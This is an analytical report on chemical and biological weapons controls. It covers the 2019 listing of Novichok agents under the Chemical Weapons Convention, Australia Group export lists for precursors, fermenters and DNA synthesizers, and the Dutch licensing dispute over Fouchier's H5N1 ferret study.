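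In March 2018 somebody used one of them in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain. The attack also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. In late June Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess sprayed its contents on her wrists and died nine days later. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers over the Skripal attack, and in December 2025 a British inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death. Russia denies involvement and has always denied making the agents.

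### Two rival proposals

Changing the Schedules is easier than amending the main articles of the treaty. A member sends a proposed change to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it and passes it to the 41-member Executive Council. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a member objects, the decision is delayed until the annual conference of all members. The conference decides by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus, so one country cannot veto a change.

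The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018. It covered two large Novichok families, including the agent reportedly used in Salisbury. Russia replied on 30 November with a five-part proposal. Two parts covered narrower versions of the same families, and the other three were new. One of the new parts covered carbamates, an unrelated class of chemicals that attack the nervous system in a similar way. The United States had studied carbamates as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized them.

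| Chemicals | Who proposed them | Result in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Two large Novichok families | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands; Russia proposed narrower versions | Entries 13 and 14 of Schedule 1, in the wider version |
| One further Novichok agent | Russia | Entry 15 |
| Two families of carbamates | Russia | Entry 16 |
| Another group that some books describe as Novichoks | Russia | Russia withdrew it |

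The Council approved the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Agency Agrees to Ban Soviet-era Nerve Agents* quotes Canada's ambassador as saying that Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break" it. In February the Council rejected the Russian proposal because members disagreed over whether the last group of chemicals in it met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the joint proposal in April, just within the deadline, and both proposals went to the conference.

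Russia suggested merging the two proposals as a compromise, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. By then the OPCW's staff had concluded that Russia's disputed group of chemicals did not meet the criteria, and in September Russia dropped it. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

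Russia's proposal looks like retaliation, since it put chemicals from old American research on the list next to chemicals from old Soviet research. But the carbamates were reasonable candidates. Costanzi and Koblentz welcome their inclusion and would like more of them listed, even though they blame Russia for the Salisbury attack.

### What listing added to an existing ban

The general purpose criterion had banned the use of Novichok agents as weapons since the CWC came into force, so The Moscow Times' headline was wrong about the law.

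Listing mostly changed the rules for people who hold the agents lawfully. Before June 2020, a defence laboratory could make a Novichok agent to test a gas mask without treating it as a Schedule 1 chemical. Now it has to make the agent at a declared facility, count the amount towards the national ceiling of 1 tonne and admit inspectors. The government must describe the facility's plans for each year in advance. A country can send samples abroad only to another member, and both must normally notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand.

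Listing also makes some violations easier to prove, which is probably its most useful effect, since intent is so hard to prove. Inspectors who find an unlisted poison in a military laboratory have to work out what it was for. But if they find several kilograms of an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, the government has broken its duty to declare it, whatever it meant to do with it.

However, members did not have to declare facilities that they had dismantled before the change took effect. Former Soviet scientists say that they first developed the Novichok agents at an institute in Shikhany. Russia announced in April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury attack, that it would demolish the site. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished by June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

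Listing the nerve agent also seems unlikely to have prevented the Salisbury attack. A government that runs a secret assassination programme will not declare it, and routine inspectors go only to declared sites. The thresholds suit programmes that make enough to supply an army, and the Salisbury attackers used an amount small enough to carry in a perfume bottle.

### Whether to keep adding chemicals

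Supporters argue that listing chemicals lets companies, customs officers and laboratories know which ones to watch. The American government also made a deterrence argument, published by HSToday, that strict verification would prevent further development of Novichok agents.

The evidence for deterrence is poor so far. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed ones but was not itself on the Schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April 2020 that the new entries left out related agents. They particularly criticised entry 15, which names one chemical when it could have named a family.

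One proposal is to list more families of chemicals. This would help with chemicals that are already known, but lists are updated only after chemists have made new ones. Negotiations can start only once governments know about an agent and are willing to discuss it, and the Novichok change took almost twenty months from the first proposal to entry into force, even with consensus at the end. National laws can take longer. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada. Thailand proposed adding the four entries to its own list of hazardous substances only in May 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Thailand Revises Hazardous Substances List, Proposes Adding 4 CWC-Controlled Substances* (2026).

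The main argument against listing is that an official list of the deadliest chemicals is also a guide for anyone who wants to make them. This argument kept the Novichok agents off the Schedules in 1993. How much it matters depends on what is already public. In 1993 it was a serious concern, because few people outside a few governments knew what the agents were. By 2018 anybody could buy Mirzayanov's book, so listing the agents revealed little. It did confirm that governments took the published structures seriously, which may be of some use to a weapons programme, but the Salisbury poisoning had already confirmed that.

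Secrecy also has drawbacks. Hotchkiss and Clapham note that there is little public information on how to identify the newly listed agents or what they break down into. Laboratories need this information to test soil or blood after an attack. Governments can share some of it confidentially with the OPCW and its laboratories, but a hospital that receives the first patient may not have it.

People may also treat the lists as the whole law. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had been killed with epibatidine, a poison found in a South American frog. They said tests on samples from his body had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of the poison. Russia maintains that he died of natural causes. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026)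 reports that Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, sent members a note calling the accusation absurd. According to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, Russia also argued that epibatidine falls outside the CWC and that the OPCW therefore could not consider the matter.

Epibatidine is not on any Schedule, but it can kill by acting on the nervous system, so it is a toxic chemical under the CWC. Rampling thanked the Director-General in March for confirming that the convention covers it. Whether Russia killed Navalny is a separate question that depends on the samples and on who had access to him in prison.

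Adding epibatidine to Schedule 1 would remove Russia's argument but do little else. A research laboratory would probably use far less than 100 g a year, so it would have nothing to declare. But sending a few milligrams to a colleague abroad would require a month's notice. Members have already had to make an exception to that rule for tiny shipments of saxitoxin, which medical laboratories use in diagnostic tests.

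There is no public sign that any government proposed a change to the Schedules in 2025 or 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a still incomplete catalogue, lists no such proposal among its 25 most recent papers, which date from mid-September to early November 2026. The OPCW has instead been working on its library of chemical data and on advice to companies. At its annual conference in late 2026, it launched guidelines to help chemical suppliers check their customers and spot suspicious orders, as Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reports. The guidelines are voluntary, but suppliers can also apply them to chemicals outside the Schedules, such as chlorine.

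## Export controls on precursors, equipment and software

Export licensing officers decide whether a chemical, a storage tank or a piece of software should leave the country, usually before anyone abroad has done anything wrong, whereas OPCW inspectors check what a factory does with a listed chemical. Licensing officers are guided by the Australia Group's lists. The group's participants revise these lists often, which makes them the clearest record of how governments have broadened what they treat as weapons-related since 1985.

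### From Iraq's suppliers to Libya's factory

In April 1984 several countries began to require licences for exports of certain chemicals, after a UN mission found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Each country wrote its own rules, and buyers exploited the differences, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), a booklet from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. Australia proposed that the countries align their rules. They first met in Brussels in June 1985, and at that stage they were concerned with precursors.

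In the late 1980s it emerged that a network of Western suppliers, centred on the West German company Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Libya maintained that the plant made medicines. Brockmann writes that the exposure led to much stronger export controls. It also showed the limits of controlling only listed chemicals, since a country that can buy a factory may be able to make its own precursors. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) now warn against the sale of "a whole plant, on any scale" designed to produce a weapons agent or a listed precursor.

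### Germs, know-how and terrorists

The group began addressing biological weapons in 1990, and by June 1993 it had finished a package of controls on microbes, toxins and the equipment for producing them. At a meeting in 1995, it amended the package after revelations about Iraq's biological programme. Participants also discussed terrorism, seven months after the Aum Shinrikyo sect had released sarin in the Tokyo underground.

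The biggest expansion came in June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September. Participants published formal guidelines for the first time and included a catch-all clause, which no other export control group had done publicly. They added eight toxins, for a total of 19, and began to control technology related to biological equipment. They also extended the controls to intangible transfers, such as emails and telephone calls. They lowered the licensing threshold for fermenters from 100 litres to 20, explicitly because of terrorists, who can do harm with much less material than an army would want.

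The version of the guidelines that Romania's National Agency for Export Controls printed in 2005 covers materials, equipment and technology. The 2015 version adds software. It also adds two factors for licensing officers to consider: the role of brokers and the risk that terrorists will get hold of the goods. In 2005 the catch-all was an extra commitment among participants. It is now in the main text, so governments outside the group also take on the catch-all when they adopt the guidelines.

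### What is on the five lists

| List | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons precursors | 91 chemicals | Sodium cyanide |
| Chemical manufacturing equipment, with related technology and software | Reactors, tanks, pumps, valves and similar equipment made of corrosion-resistant materials; toxic gas monitors | A glass-lined reactor of more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres |
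| Biological equipment, with related technology and software | 11 kinds of equipment | A fermenter of 20 litres or more |
| Human and animal pathogens and toxins | 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 2 for fungi and 22 for toxins | Ebola viruses, anthrax bacteria, ricin |
| Plant pathogens | Microbes that attack crops | |

The first list includes many chemicals that OPCW inspectors don't count. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) names 91 precursors and gives a CWC Schedule for only 40 of them. Many of the others are ordinary industrial chemicals. Mining companies use sodium cyanide to extract gold, and chip makers use hydrogen fluoride.

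Unlike the general purpose criterion, most entries on the equipment lists depend on size, material and performance. An officer can check these by measuring a tank or reading its specification, but cannot check the buyer's intentions that way. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment and Related Technology* (2026) does make one allowance for purpose. It exempts equipment specially designed for a civil use, such as food processing or water purification, if the design also makes it unsuitable for handling weapons chemicals.

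The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) exempts vaccines and packaged botulinum medicines that a government has approved for sale. A supplier can export these to a clinic without a licence under the group's rules, but would need one to ship botulinum toxin in bulk. The list also covers some of the listed microbes' genetic material.

### How an item gets onto a list

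The Australia Group publishes four factors that its participants consider:

- whether anyone has used or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons
- whether it has significant potential for such use
- whether controlling it would actually hinder weapons programmes
- whether governments could enforce the control at reasonable cost

These factors are not binding, and participants may consider others. The last two can keep a dangerous item off the lists. Chlorine, for example, easily meets the first factor, but licensing such a common chemical would be very costly and would probably stop few attackers.

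National experts first discuss new technologies in a technical meeting. Licensing and policy officials then decide on changes to the lists, usually without needing further approval from the annual plenary. Decisions require consensus, so any participant can block one. To save time, the group sometimes uses a silence procedure, under which a provisional change becomes final unless somebody objects by a set date. In February 2020, officials met in Bratislava on the 5th and 6th, and the objection period ended on the 28th. By comparison, the CWC's members took almost twenty months to add the Novichok agents to their Schedules.

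Governments then have to update their own laws, which can take much longer. The United States put the February 2020 changes into force that June, but took until 23 December 2024 to do the same for changes agreed in June 2023. Training material from the Public Health Agency of Canada mentions recent changes to the entries for isolators and DNA synthesizers that the government had not yet added to its export guide. During such delays, a manufacturer in one member country may need a licence when its competitor in another does not.

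Outside observers often complain that the group is slow to deal with new technology. Brockmann replies that it has been the most consistent of the export control groups in agreeing on changes to its lists. Some delay is also sensible, because a control needs a measurable threshold, and the right one is hard to choose while a technology is changing quickly.

AI is at an early stage of this process. Participants at the Paris plenary of 8 to 12 June 2026 discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). The previous year's statement uses the same words (Australia Group, 2025). No entry on the lists in force at the time of the meeting names AI.

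### What the group has changed since 2020

| When | Changes |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Added 24 precursors, the MERS coronavirus and certain disposable chambers for growing cells |
| May 2021 | Added software for certain DNA and RNA synthesizers |
| 2022 | Removed cholera toxin |
| 2023 | Added neosaxitoxin and one more precursor; limited the botulinum entry to neurotoxins |
| 2024 | Added automated peptide synthesizers and disposable centrifugal separators |
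| By October 2025 | Added a 91st precursor; widened the entry for DNA and RNA synthesizers |
| March 2026 | Removed lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which mice carry; reissued the chemical equipment list |

Adding the 24 precursors to the control list also extended controls to related items. *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American dual-use exports, explains that other entries refer back to the list of precursors. Once a chemical is listed, a licence is also needed for some of the technology for producing or disposing of it, and for mixtures that contain at least 30 per cent of it by weight.

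Some additions are close relatives of items already listed. Neosaxitoxin causes symptoms similar to those of saxitoxin, and the MERS virus is related to the SARS virus. The precursor added in 2023 is related to those added in 2020 but was left out then. These gaps existed because the lists mostly name individual items, whereas the CWC's Schedules often cover whole families of chemicals.

Peptide synthesizers are a newer concern. Peptides are chains of amino acids, and proteins are long ones. In its rule on these machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) notes that recent models can make chains of more than 100 amino acids. Most of the protein toxins on the list are longer than that, and their average length is about 300, but the machines are getting closer. A buyer might eventually make such a toxin without importing the toxin or the organism that produces it.

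The entry covers automated machines that can produce at least 1 millimole of peptide, so its threshold depends on quantity rather than chain length. This probably excludes small research machines, but it would also exclude a future machine that made very long chains in small amounts.

The removals are evidence that participants review old entries, but additions are far more common. The list of precursors has grown from 63 chemicals in 2005 to 91 now.

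### Where to draw the line for a DNA synthesizer

A nucleic acid synthesizer builds strands of DNA or RNA from a sequence stored on a computer. Governments worry that someone could use one to make the genes of a dangerous microbe without obtaining the microbe. But researchers also use these machines for routine work, so the group had to choose which ones need a licence.

An earlier version of the Australia Group's entry covered automated machines designed to produce continuous strands longer than 1.5 kilobases, or 1,500 genetic letters, "with error rates less than 5% in a single run". The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) lowers the length threshold to 0.5 kilobases and removes the error-rate condition. Four imaginary automated machines illustrate the effect.

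| Longest strand by design | Error rate | Licence under the old entry? | Licence under the current entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 letters | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| 1,200 letters | 0.1% | No | Yes |
| 3,000 letters | 6% | No | Yes |
| 300 letters | 0.1% | No | No |

Under the old entry, the second machine could be exported without a licence and the first could not, although for many purposes a shorter, almost perfect strand is more useful than a longer one full of mistakes. The error rate was also ambiguous, so an exporter and a licensing officer could have read the same specification differently. If it referred to individual letters, a 5 per cent rate would mean about 75 mistakes in a strand of 1,500, which would ruin most genes. If it referred to the share of finished strands that contained any mistake, it was a very demanding standard.

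The new entry is simpler and harder to avoid, but it will also become outdated. Laboratories can join short strands into longer ones, so the length a machine produces in one piece does not limit the length its owner can make. If participants respond by lowering the threshold again, they will require licences for more and more routine laboratory equipment.

The 2021 software entry depends on this one. A program needs a licence if it is designed for a listed synthesizer and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". Both conditions must hold, which matters for AI models that design genes without operating a machine. When the group lowered the threshold for synthesizers, more of them became listed, which widened the software entry even though its wording stayed the same.

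According to the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, one company or organisation objected to the words "capable of" before the United States adopted the software entry. It argued that a program might be able to do something that its developer never intended and its exporter might not know about. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a rule limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be "far too narrow".

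The bureau had the better argument. Hardly anyone sells software expressly for making pathogens, so the narrower rule would have covered almost nothing. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because the other condition depends on design, and a developer should know whether it wrote a program for a particular kind of synthesizer.

### Goods that are on no list

If a foreign company orders ten 15-litre fermenters, none is large enough to need a licence, although together they hold 150 litres. The group advises governments to warn manufacturers about small fermenters, particularly "aggregate orders", but this advice does not put the fermenters on the list.

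The catch-all may still apply if the government warns the manufacturer about the buyer. A manufacturer that already knows of a weapons purpose must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The catch-all is export control's closest equivalent to the general purpose criterion, since it covers any item and depends on purpose. But the criterion requires a legitimate purpose, whereas under the catch-all exporters may ship an unlisted item freely unless somebody has information about an illegitimate purpose. The guidelines do not require manufacturers to report a mere suspicion, which gives a dishonest manufacturer a reason not to ask questions.

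The catch-all also lacks a safeguard that applies to listed goods. If one participant refuses a licence for a listed item, another may approve an essentially identical sale to the same buyer only after consulting the first. This "no undercut" policy does not cover refusals under the catch-all. Participants are only encouraged to exchange information about those, so the buyer of the ten fermenters might be refused in one country and succeed in the next. One reason for the difference is that a catch-all refusal often rests on secret intelligence that a government may not want to share with 41 others.

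Farmers use chloropicrin, the choking agent from the allegations about Ukraine, to fumigate soil. It is on Schedule 3 of the CWC but not on the group's list of precursors, because the list covers ingredients and chloropicrin is itself a toxic chemical. At the plenaries in 2025 and 2026, participants urged all countries to place "strict and effective controls" on exports of it, but they cannot compel countries outside the group to do so.

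### How Resolution 1540 made export controls a general duty

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding. Brockmann calls it the first international legal requirement for states to have adequate export controls. The two conventions imply such controls but do not specify a licensing system.

The resolution requires states to control exports of "related materials". A footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists", if they could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. The Australia Group is an arrangement rather than a treaty, but the definition covers both, so the group's lists can help determine what a state outside it has to control.

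The resolution asks for "appropriate effective" controls, so each government can decide what suits its industry. It does not name the group or order anyone to copy its lists, and a state could argue that an arrangement it never joined is not "relevant" to it. Still, an official writing a country's first list is likely to start with an existing one. According to Brockmann, most states that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of the group's lists, often by adopting the European Union's list, which incorporates them.

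The resolution is aimed mainly at terrorists and other non-state groups, but a licensing system built for that purpose can also stop sales to governments. The group's participants welcomed this and said in 2004 that their work would play a key role in carrying out the resolution. Critics saw it as turning rules negotiated in private by a few dozen governments into a standard for everyone.

### The complaint about a closed club

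Article X of the BWC promises members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the CWC makes a similar promise about chemicals and bars members from maintaining trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. During the 1990s, non-aligned states argued that Article XI would rule out barriers to the chemical trade. They thought a state that had given up chemical weapons and accepted inspections should be able to buy chemicals like anyone else.

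They also objected to who was making the rules. The group meets in private, and a country can join only if every participant agrees. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since 2007.

Critics can cite the American rule on synthesizer software as a good example of unequal treatment. One respondent feared that the control would damage trade with allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that exports to countries in the Australia Group generally would not need a licence. A laboratory in Belgium could therefore receive the software without one, while the supplier of a similar laboratory outside the group might have to apply for a licence and wait.

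China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's non-binding resolutions on "peaceful uses" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. All 42 states in the group voted against them or abstained, and India abstained each time. Kazakhstan voted for all three, even though it was then the only country outside the group to have formally adopted the group's guidelines and lists.

Brockmann attributes much of the support to broader grievances, including sanctions and particular licensing refusals, and sees the dispute partly as a result of competition between China and the United States. The complaint could still be right. The United States had identified the 24 precursors, the cell-growing chambers and the peptide synthesizers under a 2018 law on technologies "essential to U.S. national security", and the synthesizer software went through the same process. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably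 ask whether the group was preventing weapons or protecting an American lead. But each of these items also has a plausible use in a weapons programme, and controlling each one required the agreement of countries such as India, Mexico and Argentina, which have their own reasons to resist American trade policy.

### The group's reply

Participants answer that the conventions themselves require export controls. A government can hardly keep its promise not to help anyone make the weapons if it does not know what its companies are selling. On this view, Articles X and XI protect peaceful trade, and governments use licensing to check whether trade is peaceful.

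This is a persuasive reading of the treaties. Article XI restricts only measures that are incompatible with the convention, and checking a sale for signs of a weapons programme seems compatible with it. Joining a treaty also doesn't prove that a state is complying. In May 2026 the OPCW's Director-General reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment left by Syria's former government, years after the country joined the CWC. The case for licensing is even stronger for biological goods, because the BWC has no inspectors.

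The group also maintains that the controls have little effect on trade. The American estimate of about 40 licence applications a year for peptide synthesizers supports this. But the estimate leaves out customers who never place an order because they expect delays or a refusal, so it probably understates the effect on the countries that complain. In its 2026 statement the group goes further and claims that export controls create the trust that makes trade in sensitive goods possible. This is plausible for suppliers who would otherwise avoid a risky market, but it will not persuade buyers whose suppliers were always willing to sell.

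None of these arguments justifies letting the existing participants decide who joins. Since 2014, other states have been able to declare that they follow the guidelines and lists. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan in 2015. These "adherents" receive briefings and help but have no vote on what the lists include. Brockmann recommends inviting emerging economies with strong biotechnology industries and mature export controls to begin a process that could lead to full membership. That would address much of the complaint about who makes the rules while keeping the rules. Singapore, which has advanced controls based on the group's lists, took part in an outreach session at the 2025 plenary. Any application to join would need the consent of every existing participant.

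## Controls on knowledge and research

Governments require export licences for some knowledge as well as for goods, because a weapons programme that buys a fermenter also needs people who know how to run it. The United States also restricts certain experiments before there are any results to export. In 2002, the Australia Group extended its controls to knowledge shared by email and telephone. Smith and colleagues report that the growth and international spread of biotechnology have since increased the volume of controlled transfers, particularly of software and technology.

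### What control lists mean by technology

On a control list, technology means information rather than machines. The Australia Group defines it as the "specific information" that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Assistance can be spoken, so an engineer who talks a foreign customer through a procedure by telephone may be exporting technology. Officials call this an intangible technology transfer, a term that also covers emails, downloads, remote access and teaching.

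The controls apply only to information connected to a listed item. For biological items, the information must be "directly associated with" a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment. Instructions for producing a listed toxin would qualify, but a general lecture on fermentation is unlikely to. A licence to export a fermenter also covers the minimum information the customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. Advice on growing anthrax bacteria in the fermenter would need separate approval.

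Licensing officers can measure a fermenter's capacity in litres, but they have no similar measure for advice. They have to judge whether the advice is specific enough and whether the customer needs it to make or use the listed item. Participants apply the technology controls only as far as their national laws permit, so the same advice given by telephone might need a licence in one country but not in another.

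In the European Union (EU), technology for a listed item stays controlled even if the recipient plans to use it for something unlisted, as Charatsis explains in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. For example, a customer who wants a production method for a listed toxin cannot avoid the licence by promising to use it only to make a harmless protein.

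Applied literally, these definitions would cover a good deal of university microbiology. The Australia Group therefore excludes basic scientific research, information in the public domain and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

### Where the exclusions become unclear

Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Charatsis traces this wording to the Frascati Manual, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's guide to collecting statistics on research spending. The manual was never meant to separate dangerous research from harmless research, and it notes that governments sometimes classify basic research for security reasons. The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, which made nuclear weapons possible, was basic research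 by almost any definition.

The manual also includes "oriented" basic research, which scientists do expecting that it will help solve practical problems later. Much of the work on dangerous viruses is of this kind. A scientist who studies how a virus infects cells may want to understand the process and also hope for a vaccine. The definition gives no method for deciding which aim is the main one.

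American export rules instead exempt "fundamental research", which can include applied work, if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. This test is easier to apply because officials can look for secrecy agreements instead of guessing at a scientist's main aim. But it can also exempt a dangerous result because the researchers intend to publish it.

Information is in the public domain once someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so anyone may post a microbiology textbook abroad. First publication is harder. A new method is not yet public when its inventor sends it to a foreign journal, so this exclusion does not apply. Once the journal prints it, nobody needs a licence to pass it on. A licensing office therefore gets one chance to intervene, and somebody who publishes illegally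 removes the control for everyone else. (The same exclusion matters to companies that publish the weights of their AI models.)

### The Dutch bird flu case

Both exclusions were disputed in the Netherlands after an experiment with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. The virus rarely passed between people, and nearly everyone known to have caught it had been in close contact with infected birds or contaminated places. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might behave in people.

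The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work, and Fouchier's laboratory had followed the safety rules. His team sent its paper to the American journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent a similar study to *Nature*. In December an American advisory board recommended that both journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

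Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication entirely but had no law that allowed it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), so they turned to export controls. The EU's export control list included the virus, so detailed information about producing it could count as controlled technology. In a March 2012 letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government told parliament that transferring such information required a licence.

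Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence for his H5N1 study, though publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in April, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. He applied under protest on 24 April and received the licence three days later.

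By then the scientific advice had changed. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February had urged full publication, and in March the American board reversed its position after seeing revised papers, voting 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's with some clarifications. *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Bleker, 2012), the letter in which the responsible Dutch minister announced the licence, cites only the board's advice and the American government's acceptance of it as reasons. The Dutch had insisted on making their own decision, but they relied heavily on an American assessment. *Science* published the paper in June.

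### The ruling of 2013 and the appeal of 2015

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that the government should never have required a licence. Both sides accepted that the virus was on the EU's list and that technology related to it was controlled, but they disagreed about the exclusions.

| Exclusion | Fouchier's argument | The government's argument | The district court in 2013 |
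|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scientific research | The study sought knowledge of the genetic principles behind airborne transmission | The overall aim might be fundamental, but the individual experiments had practical objectives | Making the virus airborne was a practical goal, so the exclusion did not apply |
| Public domain | Earlier publications had already described the methods and mutations | Known methods had produced new results, which is why leading journals wanted the papers | The team's choices had led to entirely new outcomes, so the exclusion did not apply |

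The court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. It held that officials should interpret the exclusions narrowly, because the EU's rules exist to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), it also ruled that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. The judges accepted that licensing could delay publication and harm science, but gave priority to preventing proliferation.

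The court's answer on the public domain is convincing. If the important information had already been in the literature, *Science* would have had little reason to publish the paper. The court's answer on basic research is weaker, because nearly every experiment has a practical goal in the sense that it tries to make something happen. On that reasoning, the exclusion might protect little besides theory and observation. But Fouchier had weakened his position by also promoting the study for its practical value to vaccine development and bird flu surveillance.

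The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in 2015 without deciding either question. Fouchier had received a licence without conditions, so winning could not improve his position, and the judges would not rule merely to guide possible future cases. They concluded that the Haarlem court should not have heard the dispute.

This left the government's practice in place but without a judgment to support it. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed by Arms Control Law, said the common opinion was that scientists still had to apply for a licence. Anyone challenging the requirement would have to wait for a refusal, or go to court instead of applying. The case therefore did not settle whether the ferret study was basic research.

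Neither court dealt with publication inside the EU. If Fouchier had published in a Dutch journal, the paper would formally have stayed within the EU, although readers elsewhere could have downloaded it within minutes. Conferences raise the same problem, and Fouchier had announced the main result at one before the licence dispute began.

It is also unclear who exports a scientific paper. The Dutch government treated the author as the exporter because an author can withdraw a paper before publication. But an editor may send the manuscript to reviewers in several other countries, and Charatsis points out that each transfer might need its own licence. A licence normally names a recipient, but a published paper is available to anyone.

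The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. Licensing them all would be a lot of work for a small office, and many of the papers would pose no serious risk. The list also did not cover some of the research that worried people. In 2013 another bird flu virus, H7N9, caused 135 known human cases and 43 deaths in China. Fouchier planned to study it too, possibly with similar experiments, and told CIDRAP that the ruling did not apply because H7N9 was not on the EU's list.

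The Dutch government recognised some of these weaknesses. In a letter to parliament in September 2012 (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*), ministers acknowledged that they had no policy for handling dual-use research when scientists apply for funding, carry out the work or publish it.

### Controlling experiments by type

The Dutch licence came too late to affect the experiment, since the virus already existed. A government has to identify such work beforehand to prevent it. American officials have tried to do this through rules on dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate biological research whose results somebody could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

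In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. They had no interest in weapons, so a rule based on their purpose would not have flagged the work.

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should review before scientists carried them out or published the results. American policies have relied on similar lists ever since.

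| Experiments in the 2004 report | Closest outcome in the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of immunization |
| Making a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Making an agent resistant to useful prevention or treatment |
| Making a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one virulent | Making an agent's consequences more harmful |
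| Making a microbe spread more easily | Making an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to disseminate |
| Changing which species a microbe infects | Changing which species or tissues an agent infects |
| Helping a microbe evade diagnosis or detection | Helping an agent evade detection, in the same entry as resistance |
| Enabling somebody to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate entry |
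| No separate entry | Making a population more susceptible to an agent |
| No separate entry | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

These lists describe what an experiment might produce, so unlike the general purpose criterion, they can cover a scientist with good motives. They also don't depend on naming the right microbe in advance. But they require someone to predict the result, and the mousepox scientists did not expect theirs.

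American officials initially limited that uncertainty by requiring special review only for research that involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed experimental effect. Their March 2012 policy, issued during the H5N1 dispute, listed 15 agents and toxins and seven effects. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions formal duties to identify and oversee this work.

In October 2014 the government also paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a separate review for research expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the two systems and extended them to many more agents. The combined policy was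 due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The 2025 order and the policy that followed

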